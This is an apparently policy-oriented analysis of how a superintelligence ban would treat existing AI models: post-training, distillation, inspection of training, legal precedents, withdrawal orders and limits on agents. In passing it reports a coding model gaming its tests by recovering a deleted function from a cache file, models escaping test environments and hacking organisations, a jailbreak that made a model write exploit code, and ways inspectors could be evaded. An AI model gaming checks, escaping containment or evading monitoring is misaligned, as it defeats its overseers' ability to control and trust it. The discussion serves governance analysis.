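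Cursor then built another model, Composer 2.5, from Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model started from the same checkpoint as Composer 2 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it placed third on an independent index of coding agents. OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the GPT-4o base model, and that post-training drove 18 months of gains. A ban that stopped new pretraining in 2024 but allowed post-training would therefore not have stopped most of what OpenAI did next.

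There seem to be limits to how far post-training can improve an old base model. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, and Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much compute. Neither company would need to work on pretraining if post-training alone were enough. A strict limit on new models that left post-training unrestricted would probably slow progress considerably, but only after several more rounds of improvement.

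**Distillation**, training one model on another's outputs, leaves the teacher's weights untouched, so a freeze on the teacher doesn't prevent it. The *s1* run was a small example. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, during which a model produces an enormous number of attempts, called rollouts, that developers usually discard after one use. The paper finds that saved rollouts hold the gains from the training. Somebody who has them could then train another copy of the model on them without repeating the heavy computation needed to generate them.

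So a freeze has to cover training records as well as weights. Otherwise, a company could finish its reinforcement learning the week before the cut-off, keep the records, and use them later to improve a permitted model within the post-training limit. For runs too small to need approval, inspectors would have to rely on a ban on keeping or using such records. Insiders might report a breach, but chip monitoring would not detect it.

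**New tools** can make a difference comparable to further training. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 on Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard with Anthropic's Claude Code software, and 65.4 in Anthropic's own report. That gap of about seven points is half of what Cursor gained on the same test by retraining Kimi. If a ban freezes only a model's weights, its scores will probably keep rising. Limits on what an agent may do with its tools are a separate matter.

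**Longer reasoning** also doesn't change the weights. When Muennighoff and colleagues made their model continue whenever it tried to stop early, it got 17 of the 30 competition questions right instead of 15. Repeated attempts can help even more when a program can check the answers. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of solving the problem at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10). In practice, attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the real gain is smaller.

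Epoch AI points out that training costs are spread across all of a model's users, but the provider pays for this extra thinking on every request. It also finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls fast, so expense alone will not limit a frozen model for long. A law could cap the tokens a model uses for each answer, but a customer could get around the cap by pasting in the unfinished work and asking the model to continue.

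Scher and colleagues recognise some of this. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that don't change a model's weights, "such as prompting". Yet they warn in their commentary on reviews that a new prompting method could make an old AI perform much better on an important test, and they would have the Coalition Technical Body track such methods. The body could then tighten the thresholds. None of those thresholds limits how an old model may be prompted, so tightening them would be an indirect remedy at best.

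### Why reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use

To enforce a limit on post-training, inspectors have to recognise post-training in a data centre that is also running models for customers. Reinforcement learning makes this hard because it consists largely of inference. At every training step, the model must generate a new batch of attempts before a program can adjust the model's weights.

Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step, though its own tests found 49% with short answers and 58% with longer ones. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model, and above 95% when the developers allowed longer answers.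 Longer reasoning therefore makes training look more like running a busy chat service, because more of the time goes to generating text.

Scher and colleagues planned to tell training from inference partly by the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections than inference did, so inspectors could install slow cables that would let chips run a model but not train one. Cursor's work on Composer 2 shows a way around much of that restriction. It ran the inference for reinforcement learning on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After each step, these clusters downloaded only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. A 25-gigabit-per-second connection, the speed at which the MIRI draft starts to treat separate machines as one cluster, could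 deliver five gigabytes in under two seconds.

Slow cables would therefore have left most of Cursor's operation intact, but they would have stopped the central cluster that adjusted the weights. Limiting cable speed works if inspectors find that cluster, which may be a small part of the operation.

Inspectors could detect training by checking whether a model's weights change. An ordinary chat service can run the same weights for months, while a server generating attempts for reinforcement learning must load new ones after almost every step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring changes to values in a chip's memory, and estimates that such a method could be ready in less than three years. It rejects the simpler method of checking the numerical precision of the calculations, because developers also train with low-precision numbers. Inspectors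 could also use a power meter outside the operator's control. In simulations, the method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) could usually distinguish a large synchronised training run from inference, although permitted fine-tuning leaves a similar power trace.

Checking for changes in the weights would fail if a company collected its training material from ordinary customers. Cursor already uses Composer's conversations with real users as a training signal and produces a new version about every five hours, a rate of about 1,750 a year. Inspectors could not tell which inference was used for training, because all of it also served customers. Under a freeze, they would have to watch for when the company used the saved conversations to adjust the weights. They could also require a registered fingerprint for each version in service and ask the company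 to account for any new one.

The compute limit becomes harder to apply when the attempts a model is trained on are also its answers to paying customers. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights. A sensible reading includes the compute used to generate the attempts, but they don't say whether it still counts when the attempts also served customers. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on it takes about six, so leaving out the attempts would omit roughly a quarter of the total, and more if the developer discarded many of them.

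An inspector also can't convert chip-hours into FLOP without knowing what the chips were doing. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the reinforcement learning speeds, a thousand H100s would take between 6 and 23 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP, compared with just over two days at half their rated speed. An inspector who assumed half speed could wrongly conclude that a company had broken the limit.

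These difficulties threaten the promise to keep current services running. If the Coalition Technical Body can't be confident that a set of chips is doing only permitted work, the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch them off. A chat service could therefore have to shut down even though its model was lawful and its owner had changed nothing. Scher and colleagues expected monitoring to be manageable partly because, in August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence just by running. AI has since taken on a good part of the research at Anthropic, so inspectors might now have to examine what a permitted model is working on. According to the draft's commentary, this is much harder than detecting a new model in training.

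### What happens to a frozen product

A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data. Web search makes up for much of this, so a frozen chatbot could still report last week's election result. It would do worse at tasks that need current knowledge throughout, such as coding. Software libraries change constantly, and by 2029 a coding model from 2026 would recommend functions that no longer exist unless it looked up each one.

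Providers could fix this by training the model on newer text, and the MIRI allowance would probably cover a modest refresh each year. But new knowledge also improves ability, so a regulator can't easily approve the first and refuse the second. Cursor gave copies of a smaller open model different amounts of extra training on code, then put them all through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting Cursor's own code earned higher rewards afterwards.

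A model's weaknesses also get worse with age. People keep discovering prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules, and an agent that reads web pages can fall for instructions an attacker has hidden in one. If the model never changes, attackers can refine a trick for years and share it. Providers can add filters for known tricks, but retraining is sometimes the only way to correct the model's tendency to be fooled, and a freeze on the weights would forbid it.

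Some faults come from training. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor found through monitoring that the model was getting around its tasks, in one case by decoding a leftover cache file to recover a function that the test had deleted. If Cursor had found this behaviour after a cut-off date, a strict freeze would have kept it in the product permanently. This is a strong argument for MIRI's compute allowance over a fixed fingerprint, even though the allowance also permits improvements unrelated to safety.

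Even a model nobody wants to change has to move to new machines, since AI chips usually last only a few years. Engineers also keep finding faster ways to run models, some of which slightly change the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which is about speeding up reinforcement learning, sorts such methods by the checks they need. A method that is supposed to be exact must produce identical outputs, while a lossy one must also pass a test of whether the model's overall pattern of answers has shifted. A regulator could use the same distinction, approving exact methods automatically and testing a sample of answers for the rest.

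A freeze would help some customers and hurt others. A hospital or bank that has spent months checking one version of a model benefits from knowing that it won't change, and providers already sell dated versions for this reason. Other customers would have a model that was slowly going out of date and, under a cap as low as MIRI's, could not legally buy a better one. The provider could also raise its prices or withdraw the model, because a freeze would let it keep offering the model without requiring it to. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and removed it again the following February. Under a freeze, those users would have lost GPT-4o without getting a stronger replacement.

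### Two legal precedents

Under Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act, providers that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, whereas newer models had to comply from the start. The duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and providers of the most powerful models must also test them and reduce serious risks. A company can do nearly all of this for a finished model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines don't require providers to retrain an old model where they cannot undo what they did in the past.

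Under the guidelines, a model that its own provider trains further generally remains the same model, so an update doesn't start a new compliance period. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible as a provider if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP, that would be about 3×10^25, over 300 times MIRI's limit on post-training. Crossing the European threshold brings paperwork, while crossing MIRI's would be illegal. Still, a ban that borrowed the European rule would allow companies to transform their old models.

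American law on machine guns has an exemption with no end date. In 1986, Congress banned civilians from possessing or transferring machine guns, except those lawfully possessed before 19 May of that year. The exempt guns had to be registered with the federal government, and owners may still sell them with its approval. Nobody can add new guns to the civilian supply, which was about 176,000 by a federal count from 2016 and can only shrink. An M16 rifle that cost around a thousand dollars in the mid-1980s now sells for tens of thousands.

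Congress fixed the number of machine guns in the registry but did not stop owners from improving the weapons they fire. The law generally identifies the gun with its receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, and the owner may replace the barrel and most other components. Some people registered only an auto sear, a small part that makes a rifle fire automatically, and they may lawfully fit it into a rifle made last year. A registered weights file with new tools around it is in much the same position.

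The right precedent for a ban depends on whether an old model can comply with the new rule. A company can write missing documents or run missing tests by a deadline, so the European approach works for those duties. But it can't reduce the compute it has already used for training, so a deadline for meeting a compute cap would be a delayed order to withdraw the model. A drafter who wants to keep the model in use needs a lasting exemption like the one for machine guns.

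The machine-gun exemption relies on each gun being in only one place at a time. A provider can run a registered model on ten thousand chips this year and a million the next, so the same weights could do a hundred times as much work. To have the same effect as the 1986 law, a ban would also have to limit the number of chips that run existing models. The MIRI draft comes fairly close, because it would let the Executive Council cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces worn-out chips and allows modest growth.

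## Ordering a deployed model withdrawn

A government that relies on a registry of old models, a compute allowance for updates or a limit on chips is assuming that existing models are safe enough to keep running. If it decides that one is not, it can order the provider to stop serving the model, to remove a dangerous ability and keep serving it, or to delete the weights. A provider that has only stopped serving a model can restart it in a day. Once the weights are deleted, the model can return only if somebody kept a copy or can afford to repeat the training.

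### What the British and American bills allow

The two national ban bills contain five powers that could take a model off the market.

| Power | When it applies | Who decides | How long it lasts | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction (UK) | A person intentionally deployed or operated an ASI system | A court | Permanently | The state takes them and destroys them |
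| Emergency direction (UK) | A listed skill is at or near a level that threatens national security | Home Secretary | Six months, renewable | The owner keeps them |
| Suspension notice (UK) | A breach is likely, and the activity could contribute to developing ASI | Home Secretary | As the notice states | The owner keeps them |
| Destruction order (US) | The system is superintelligence | New AI department | Permanently | The department supervises their destruction |
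| Refusal of a charter (US) | A company sells advanced AI without one | New AI department | Until the company gets one | Published accounts do not cover this |

Under ControlAI's bill, a court that convicts a company of operating an ASI system can fine it £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continues. For a company with annual sales of £20 billion, that comes to £2 billion plus up to about £2.7 million a day. The court must also order the forfeiture of every relevant "development or deployment artefact", which covers weights, training data, source code, research records, computing hardware, and any copy, derivative or backup of these.

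That clause does not protect an innocent owner. If the model ran on a cloud company's chips, a literal reading would require the court to order the chips destroyed too. "Derivative" could cover a version a customer had fine-tuned, or a small model trained on the larger model's answers.

It is less clear whether the clause covers the weights of an ordinary chat model. It covers only items used in or produced by the development, deployment or operation "of an ASI system". But a company can commit the development offence by materially improving a model's hacking skill, even if the model is far from superintelligence. Its lawyers would argue that no ASI system exists, so there is nothing to forfeit. The prosecutor would argue that "development" includes work that never reached its goal. Parliament ought to settle this, because deleting a product that many people use is too large a penalty to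 leave to interpretation.

A complicated corporate trial can take years, so in practice the Home Secretary would act first. The emergency direction fits this case better than the suspension notice, which requires the Home Secretary to believe that continuing the activity risks contributing to the *development* of an ASI system. That is hard to say of a company that only runs a finished model. Before giving an emergency direction, the Home Secretary must consider how severe and imminent the risk is, how the order would affect lawful activity and whether something milder would do. The direction must set out the grounds and the evidence. Anyone who disobeys it without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison. The bill puts no limit on the number of renewals, though each needs a statement to Parliament. It creates no right of appeal, so a company would have to seek judicial review.

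Since the British bill has no transitional clause, the three months before it comes into force are all the notice a company would get.

The American bill would give officials more of the job. Sanders and Casar want the department to ensure the removal of dangerous capabilities, including "subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and never do business again. Customers would lose all of the company's products, including the harmless ones. But a liquidator normally sells a dissolved company's assets to pay its debts, and the sponsors reserve destruction for superintelligence, so the weights of a model that is dangerous but not superintelligent could end up with another firm.

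The charter rule would affect far more models than the destruction power. Stan reports that anyone who "sells" advanced AI would need a charter, but only after the pause. Until then, a model already on sale could stay on sale, possibly for years, because Congress would first have to fund a new cabinet department and the department would have to write its rules. The requirement would then apply to every seller at once. Read literally, "sells" includes Amazon and Microsoft, which resell other companies' models, and perhaps any software firm with a chatbot in its product.

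Roll Call describes a rule requiring approval before public deployment, but it is too late for a model that went on sale in 2025 to get that approval. Unless the department treated each day of service as a new deployment, the rule would not apply to old models, and only the charter would cover them.

Accounts of the American bill mention no transition period for existing sellers. If the department took a year to process an application, a company would have to switch off a model that nobody had found dangerous or sell it illegally. Congress faced a similar problem in 1962, when it first required proof that medicines worked, including those that regulators had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. The older drugs stayed on sale while the Food and Drug Administration reviewed them. The review ran into the 1980s and found about a thousand of some 3,400 products ineffective. An AI department could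 also let existing models stay in service during its review, but it would need a deadline, because a review that long would outlast any model.

Under the text on Congress.wiki, Senator Hawley's testing bill would also require a provider that missed a filing to pay the daily fine or stop the service until it had filed.

### How a rule about foreigners took Fable 5 from everyone

In June 2026, with no superintelligence ban in force, the US government forced the most capable model on general sale off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of trusted partners working on defensive security. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that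 Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and that officials did not object.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon called administration officials with its findings on Thursday evening. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

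People still disagree about how much those calls mattered. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists fears of unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, relays two more theories. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the administration was continuing its quarrel with Anthropic over military use of Claude.

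The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. It suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. By that night the models were off for all customers, Americans included. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

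Anthropic shut everybody out because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the order took effect at once. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that customers of a cloud service typically sign up with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for their citizenship. A provider can guess a customer's country from an internet address, but cheap software can disguise the address, and location doesn't establish nationality. The order covered a French engineer in San Francisco but not an American in Paris. Given a few weeks, Anthropic could probably have checked the staff of its larger business customers, as banks check their customers, but it had only a few hours.

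The legal basis was probably the Export Administration Regulations, according to Lawfare. Under these rules, a company that shares restricted technology with a foreign colleague in its American office counts as having exported it to the colleague's country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security notes that Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Using one to restrict people who only type questions into a hosted model was new. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether potential access to a model's answers counts as a "release". Anthropic complied and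 negotiated, so no court ruled on the question.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, until 1 July. Mythos 5 came back sooner for some customers, after the government approved its return on 26 June to a group that included over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This is a useful precedent for a ban because a government can approve a list of named organisations even if it cannot sort millions of anonymous accounts.

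Customers had been using the model for three days when it was withdrawn. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that it disappeared immediately from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Sessions in progress began to fail, and new requests went to another model without notice, so some users may not have known which model was answering. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, and most work could move to them. The harm to customers was therefore modest, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a government withdrew a model that hospitals and software firms had relied on for two years.

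### The terms on which Fable 5 returned

Anthropic kept all of the model's abilities and trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Subscribers on most plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer for access because Anthropic restored its own platforms first.

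Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign its own staff to work beside the official testers, warn promptly of serious bypasses, and set aside some computing power for government research. No statute required these promises, but a company has little choice about making them when an official can shut off its main product at short notice. Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown threatened Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

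This is the closest thing the American ban bill has to a test of "removing dangerous capabilities". The filter works as long as Anthropic runs the model, but the hacking skill is still in the weights, and anyone who stole them would have it without the filter. A department that accepted the filter as removal would be supervising a product's safeguards while leaving the model's abilities intact. If it demanded more, it would have to find out whether anyone can permanently erase a skill from a model.

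It is much less clear whether the shutdown made anybody safer. Anthropic tested other models on the task in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had a clear interest in publishing that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. Testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the change.

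The officials still had some reason to worry. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled humans, and only safeguards kept the public from using that ability. One bypass that exposed a minor skill did not prove that another would expose the rest, but officials could not quickly rule it out. A temporary suspension with a published reason would have been defensible, but the order had no explanation or end date, which makes it harder to defend. Under the British bill, the Home Secretary would at least have had to state the evidence, consider a milder remedy such as the new classifier, and renew the order after six months or let it lapse.

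Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic wants its models to stay on sale, but the comparison with existing tools is also the right one for a withdrawal order, because withdrawing a model removes only what it can do beyond the next best one available.

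### The European procedure

The European Union has had a statutory procedure for withdrawing general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect. The Commission can evaluate a model and ask its provider to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93, it can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". As the Act defines these terms for AI systems in general, withdrawal stops further supply of a product, and a recall also disables it for those who already have it. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

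These powers apply to ordinary chat models as well as to superintelligence. But the Commission would struggle to act against an older model for breaching the Act's duties before the model's grace period ends in August 2027. The Act doesn't provide for destroying a general-purpose model's weights, and an American company could keep selling a withdrawn model outside the Union.

A ban limited to one market is also easier to obey than the June order was, because a provider can estimate a user's location much more easily than it can establish their nationality. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. It returned with clearer privacy notices and an age check. People could get around the block with a VPN, but users in other countries kept their service.

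### Switching off, deleting and proving it

Anthropic needed only hours to stop serving its two models. But when a provider cuts off customers, the weights stay loaded on its servers and its staff can still use them, so an order aimed at a dangerous model must also explicitly cover in-house use.

A withdrawal also has to reach cloud companies, because they sell access through their own platforms and may hold the weights on their own machines. The British bill lets the Home Secretary direct anyone who developed or operates the system, so a cloud company would probably need its own order. Customers may also have fine-tuned versions that run under other names, and the provider has to use its records to find them.

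A provider can't reach copies on isolated government networks. In 2024 Microsoft installed GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection, and only people inside that network could remove it. The British bill's prohibitions bind the Crown, so ministries may not operate ASI systems either. But the part on emergency directions and suspension notices has no clause binding the Crown, and British statutes normally don't bind the Crown without one. The Home Secretary could therefore probably order a company to switch off a model, but would probably have to persuade the Ministry of Defence to do so.

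If the order is to delete the weights, the provider first needs a list of every copy, including backups and intermediate versions saved during training. It can then overwrite the files or shred the drives. If every stored copy is encrypted, destroying the key is quicker, but servers running the model hold a decrypted copy in memory and must also be shut down.

An inspector can watch all of this and still not know whether another copy exists. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Copying it uses up no material that an inspector could count afterwards. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they can account for uranium. After South Africa dismantled its six atomic bombs, the International Atomic Energy Agency used its enrichment plant's production records to compare the uranium the plant had made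 with the uranium the country declared.

In 2021, in the nearest American precedent, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. For a superintelligence ban, sworn statements would need support from access logs, rewards for whistle-blowers and heavy penalties for lying. The British bill would protect whistle-blowers and make it a crime to hide information that its monitoring and precaution rules require. With these measures, a company that secretly kept its model would run a serious risk of exposure each time an employee left.

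A government may also have reasons to keep a copy of a withdrawn model. If a capability ceiling compares new models with a reference model, testers need that model in working order. The British bill lets the Home Secretary order a company to preserve weights during an investigation, and lets a court exempt them from destruction as evidence. It makes no exception for safety research or for use as a reference model.

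### Whether to pull today's models

The argument for withdrawing present models starts with what they have already done. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's escaped system got into four publicly available services besides Hugging Face. Claude models reached the internet from external evaluators' test environments and broke into the systems of three organisations. A misconfigured test at Meta let one of its models hack another company. All these models were being tested, so an order that only stopped sales would not have prevented the incidents. The incidents support a ban on running such models anywhere, including in the laboratory, or much stricter rules for testing.

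A better argument for withdrawal is that an existing model gives a head start to anyone who wants to build a stronger one. A freeze is meant to stop the owner from using it that way, but it does not stop a thief or an owner who cheats. If a treaty capped new training at 10^24 FLOP and the flagship models' weights had been deleted, a cheater would have to repeat a training run at least a hundred times as large as the cap, which would take enough chips for inspectors to notice. Withdrawal would also make inspection simpler, because a data centre full of busy chips would be suspicious if there were no large models to serve.

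Security experts who opposed the June order mostly argued that other models would soon have the same capabilities. "It's not one model; it's the general trend of technology," the researcher Bruce Schneier says in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*. Schneier expected rivals to match Fable 5 within months and open-source models to follow slightly later, and thought that cheap models with better prompting could already match its performance. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security firm Veracode, asked whether the restriction reduced the risk or mainly slowed down the people trying to make systems safer. The order immediately took Mythos 5 away from its authorised users, who were defenders, while attackers could turn to other models.

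This is a strong objection to withdrawing one company's model and a weaker one to withdrawing every model above a threshold. But a general withdrawal would be much more disruptive. In June, customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, one version behind. If a treaty also forbade possessing or using any system above 10^24 FLOP, as Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft does, customers, hospitals, schools and the security teams that patch software would have to fall back on much weaker models. Less scrupulous users would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

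Withdrawing a model would also hurt allies. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the June order left foreign users to choose between models they could lose at any time and domestic or open-source ones, largely from China. Companies that choose the second option will use models that no government can switch off. A country that withdraws models on its own may therefore have less control over what people use, at least abroad. This favours withdrawing models by treaty, or withdrawing a model only when it is clearly more dangerous than its substitutes.

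Withdrawal could also discourage people from looking for faults. Amazon reported a flaw, and its own cloud customers lost the model the next day. A company that expects a report to lead to a shutdown may test less thoroughly, or report its rivals' faults more readily than its own. A statute could reduce this risk by giving a provider a fixed time to fix a reported flaw, unless there were signs that someone was already exploiting the flaw to do serious harm.

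### Who pays for a withdrawn model

The British bill contains no compensation clause, and accounts of the American one mention none. When Britain banned handguns in 1997, after the Dunblane school shooting, it paid owners roughly £90 million for more than 160,000 guns. Dealers also sought compensation for lost trade, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected one such claim in 2000, reasoning that future income is not a possession. Because nearly all of a model's value is future income, that precedent suggests a company might recover something for its confiscated hardware but little for the weights, whatever it had spent on training them.

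Customers would probably get less. A subscriber might get a refund for the unused part of the month, but contracts for online services usually let the provider suspend them when the law requires it. A firm that had rebuilt its billing department around an agent would have to rebuild it again at its own expense. Notice would help these customers more than a right to sue, and the British bill does not prevent an emergency direction from phasing out a model over several months where the danger allows.

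In December 2018 the US Justice Department classified bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, as machine guns. It gave owners about three months to destroy them or hand them in, without payment. A federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation in 2021. Three years later the Supreme Court held that the classification had been unlawful, but owners who obeyed had already destroyed their bump stocks or handed them in. A court could likewise misread a ban's definition of superintelligence, which lawyers already interpret in several ways, and order the deletion of a model's weights when the ban doesn't cover that model. To keep such a mistake reversible, the court could have an independent custodian hold the weights, sealed and unused, until the company has exhausted its appeals.

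## Restricting agents built on permitted models

A government could keep a model in service but limit what it may do without a person's involvement. This would preserve uses that nobody objects to, which withdrawing the model would end. A hospital could still use it to summarise notes, for example, but nobody could give it passwords and leave it running for a week. Providers could comply without changing the weights, because much of an agent's freedom to act comes from the scaffolding around the model. Anthony Aguirre's three-part test depends on such limits, since a strong general-purpose model passes only while its autonomy stays low.

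### Five limits and who could check them

| What the rule limits | Example | Who could check | Easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and accounts | No command line, no access to a bank account | The provider, and the bank or website at the other end | Describe the tool as something harmless |
| Length of unsupervised work | A person must reply every two hours | The provider | A script that types "continue" |
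| Copies working together | No more than ten on one project | The provider or cloud company | Open several accounts |
| Compute per task | A fixed number of tokens | The provider, from its billing records | Split the task |
| Steps without approval | A person signs each plan before work starts | An inspector with the company's records | Sign without reading |

The provider can check most of these limits because a hosted model can act only by writing requests to use tools. The customer's software carries out each request and sends back the result, and the model then writes its next request. These requests and results pass through the provider's computers, even when the tool runs on the customer's. But the provider knows the tool only by the customer's description, so it may not notice a payment system labelled "notepad". The bank sees the payment but doesn't know whether a person or an agent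 ordered it. A rule about accounts would work better if banks and websites had to ask whether a person or an agent was using the account.

Compute is the easiest thing to measure, since providers already count tokens for billing. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a post quoted in Wheatley's (2026) *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But a limit per task would be hard to enforce, because a provider can't know that twenty small jobs from one customer belong together. A monthly allowance per customer would solve that problem, but an allowance large enough for a bank with 50,000 employees would be far too large for two people with a dangerous plan.

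To enforce a limit on copies, a provider has to distinguish a thousand agents on one project from a thousand customers with one agent each. It can do this if the agents exchange messages through its systems, but it will find it much harder if they coordinate by editing a shared file on the customer's own machine.

### How long agents can work alone

To set a time limit, drafters need some idea of what an agent can do in that time. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model.

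METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

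The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Drafters would therefore gain little by negotiating over a limit within that range.

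These are hours of human work, and an agent may need far fewer. A limit on an agent's running time therefore restricts less than it seems to, and it restricts even less as agents get faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with updated scaffolding, completes a set of web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Under a rule that let agents run unattended for two hours, an agent could have done almost twice as much of that work after the upgrade.

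Agents still do worse on work that can't be checked automatically. Faisal reports that no model met METR's standard on work that calls for judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Mandatory human approval would currently add little burden to such work, since people have to check it anyway. It would add much more to programming, where automated tests can confirm success. Most of the effect of any agent rule would also fall on programming, because it accounts for close to half of agents' tool calls in a study by Anthropic that The Decoder describes.

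### When a system has a skill "independently"

ControlAI's British bill restricts improvement in hacking and three other skills if a system can exercise them "independently". Under section 5, a system still counts as independent if human involvement is nominal, subordinate, or short of "meaningful human direction or control over the material steps". For example, an agent would still be independent if an employee clicked "yes" to whatever it proposed.

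The test is what the system can do, however its owner uses it. Suppose a specialist at a security firm chooses every target and method for the firm's hacking agent. If the agent could do the same job alone, it has the skill independently, and section 5 bars the firm from setting out to make it materially better, even with a human approving its work.

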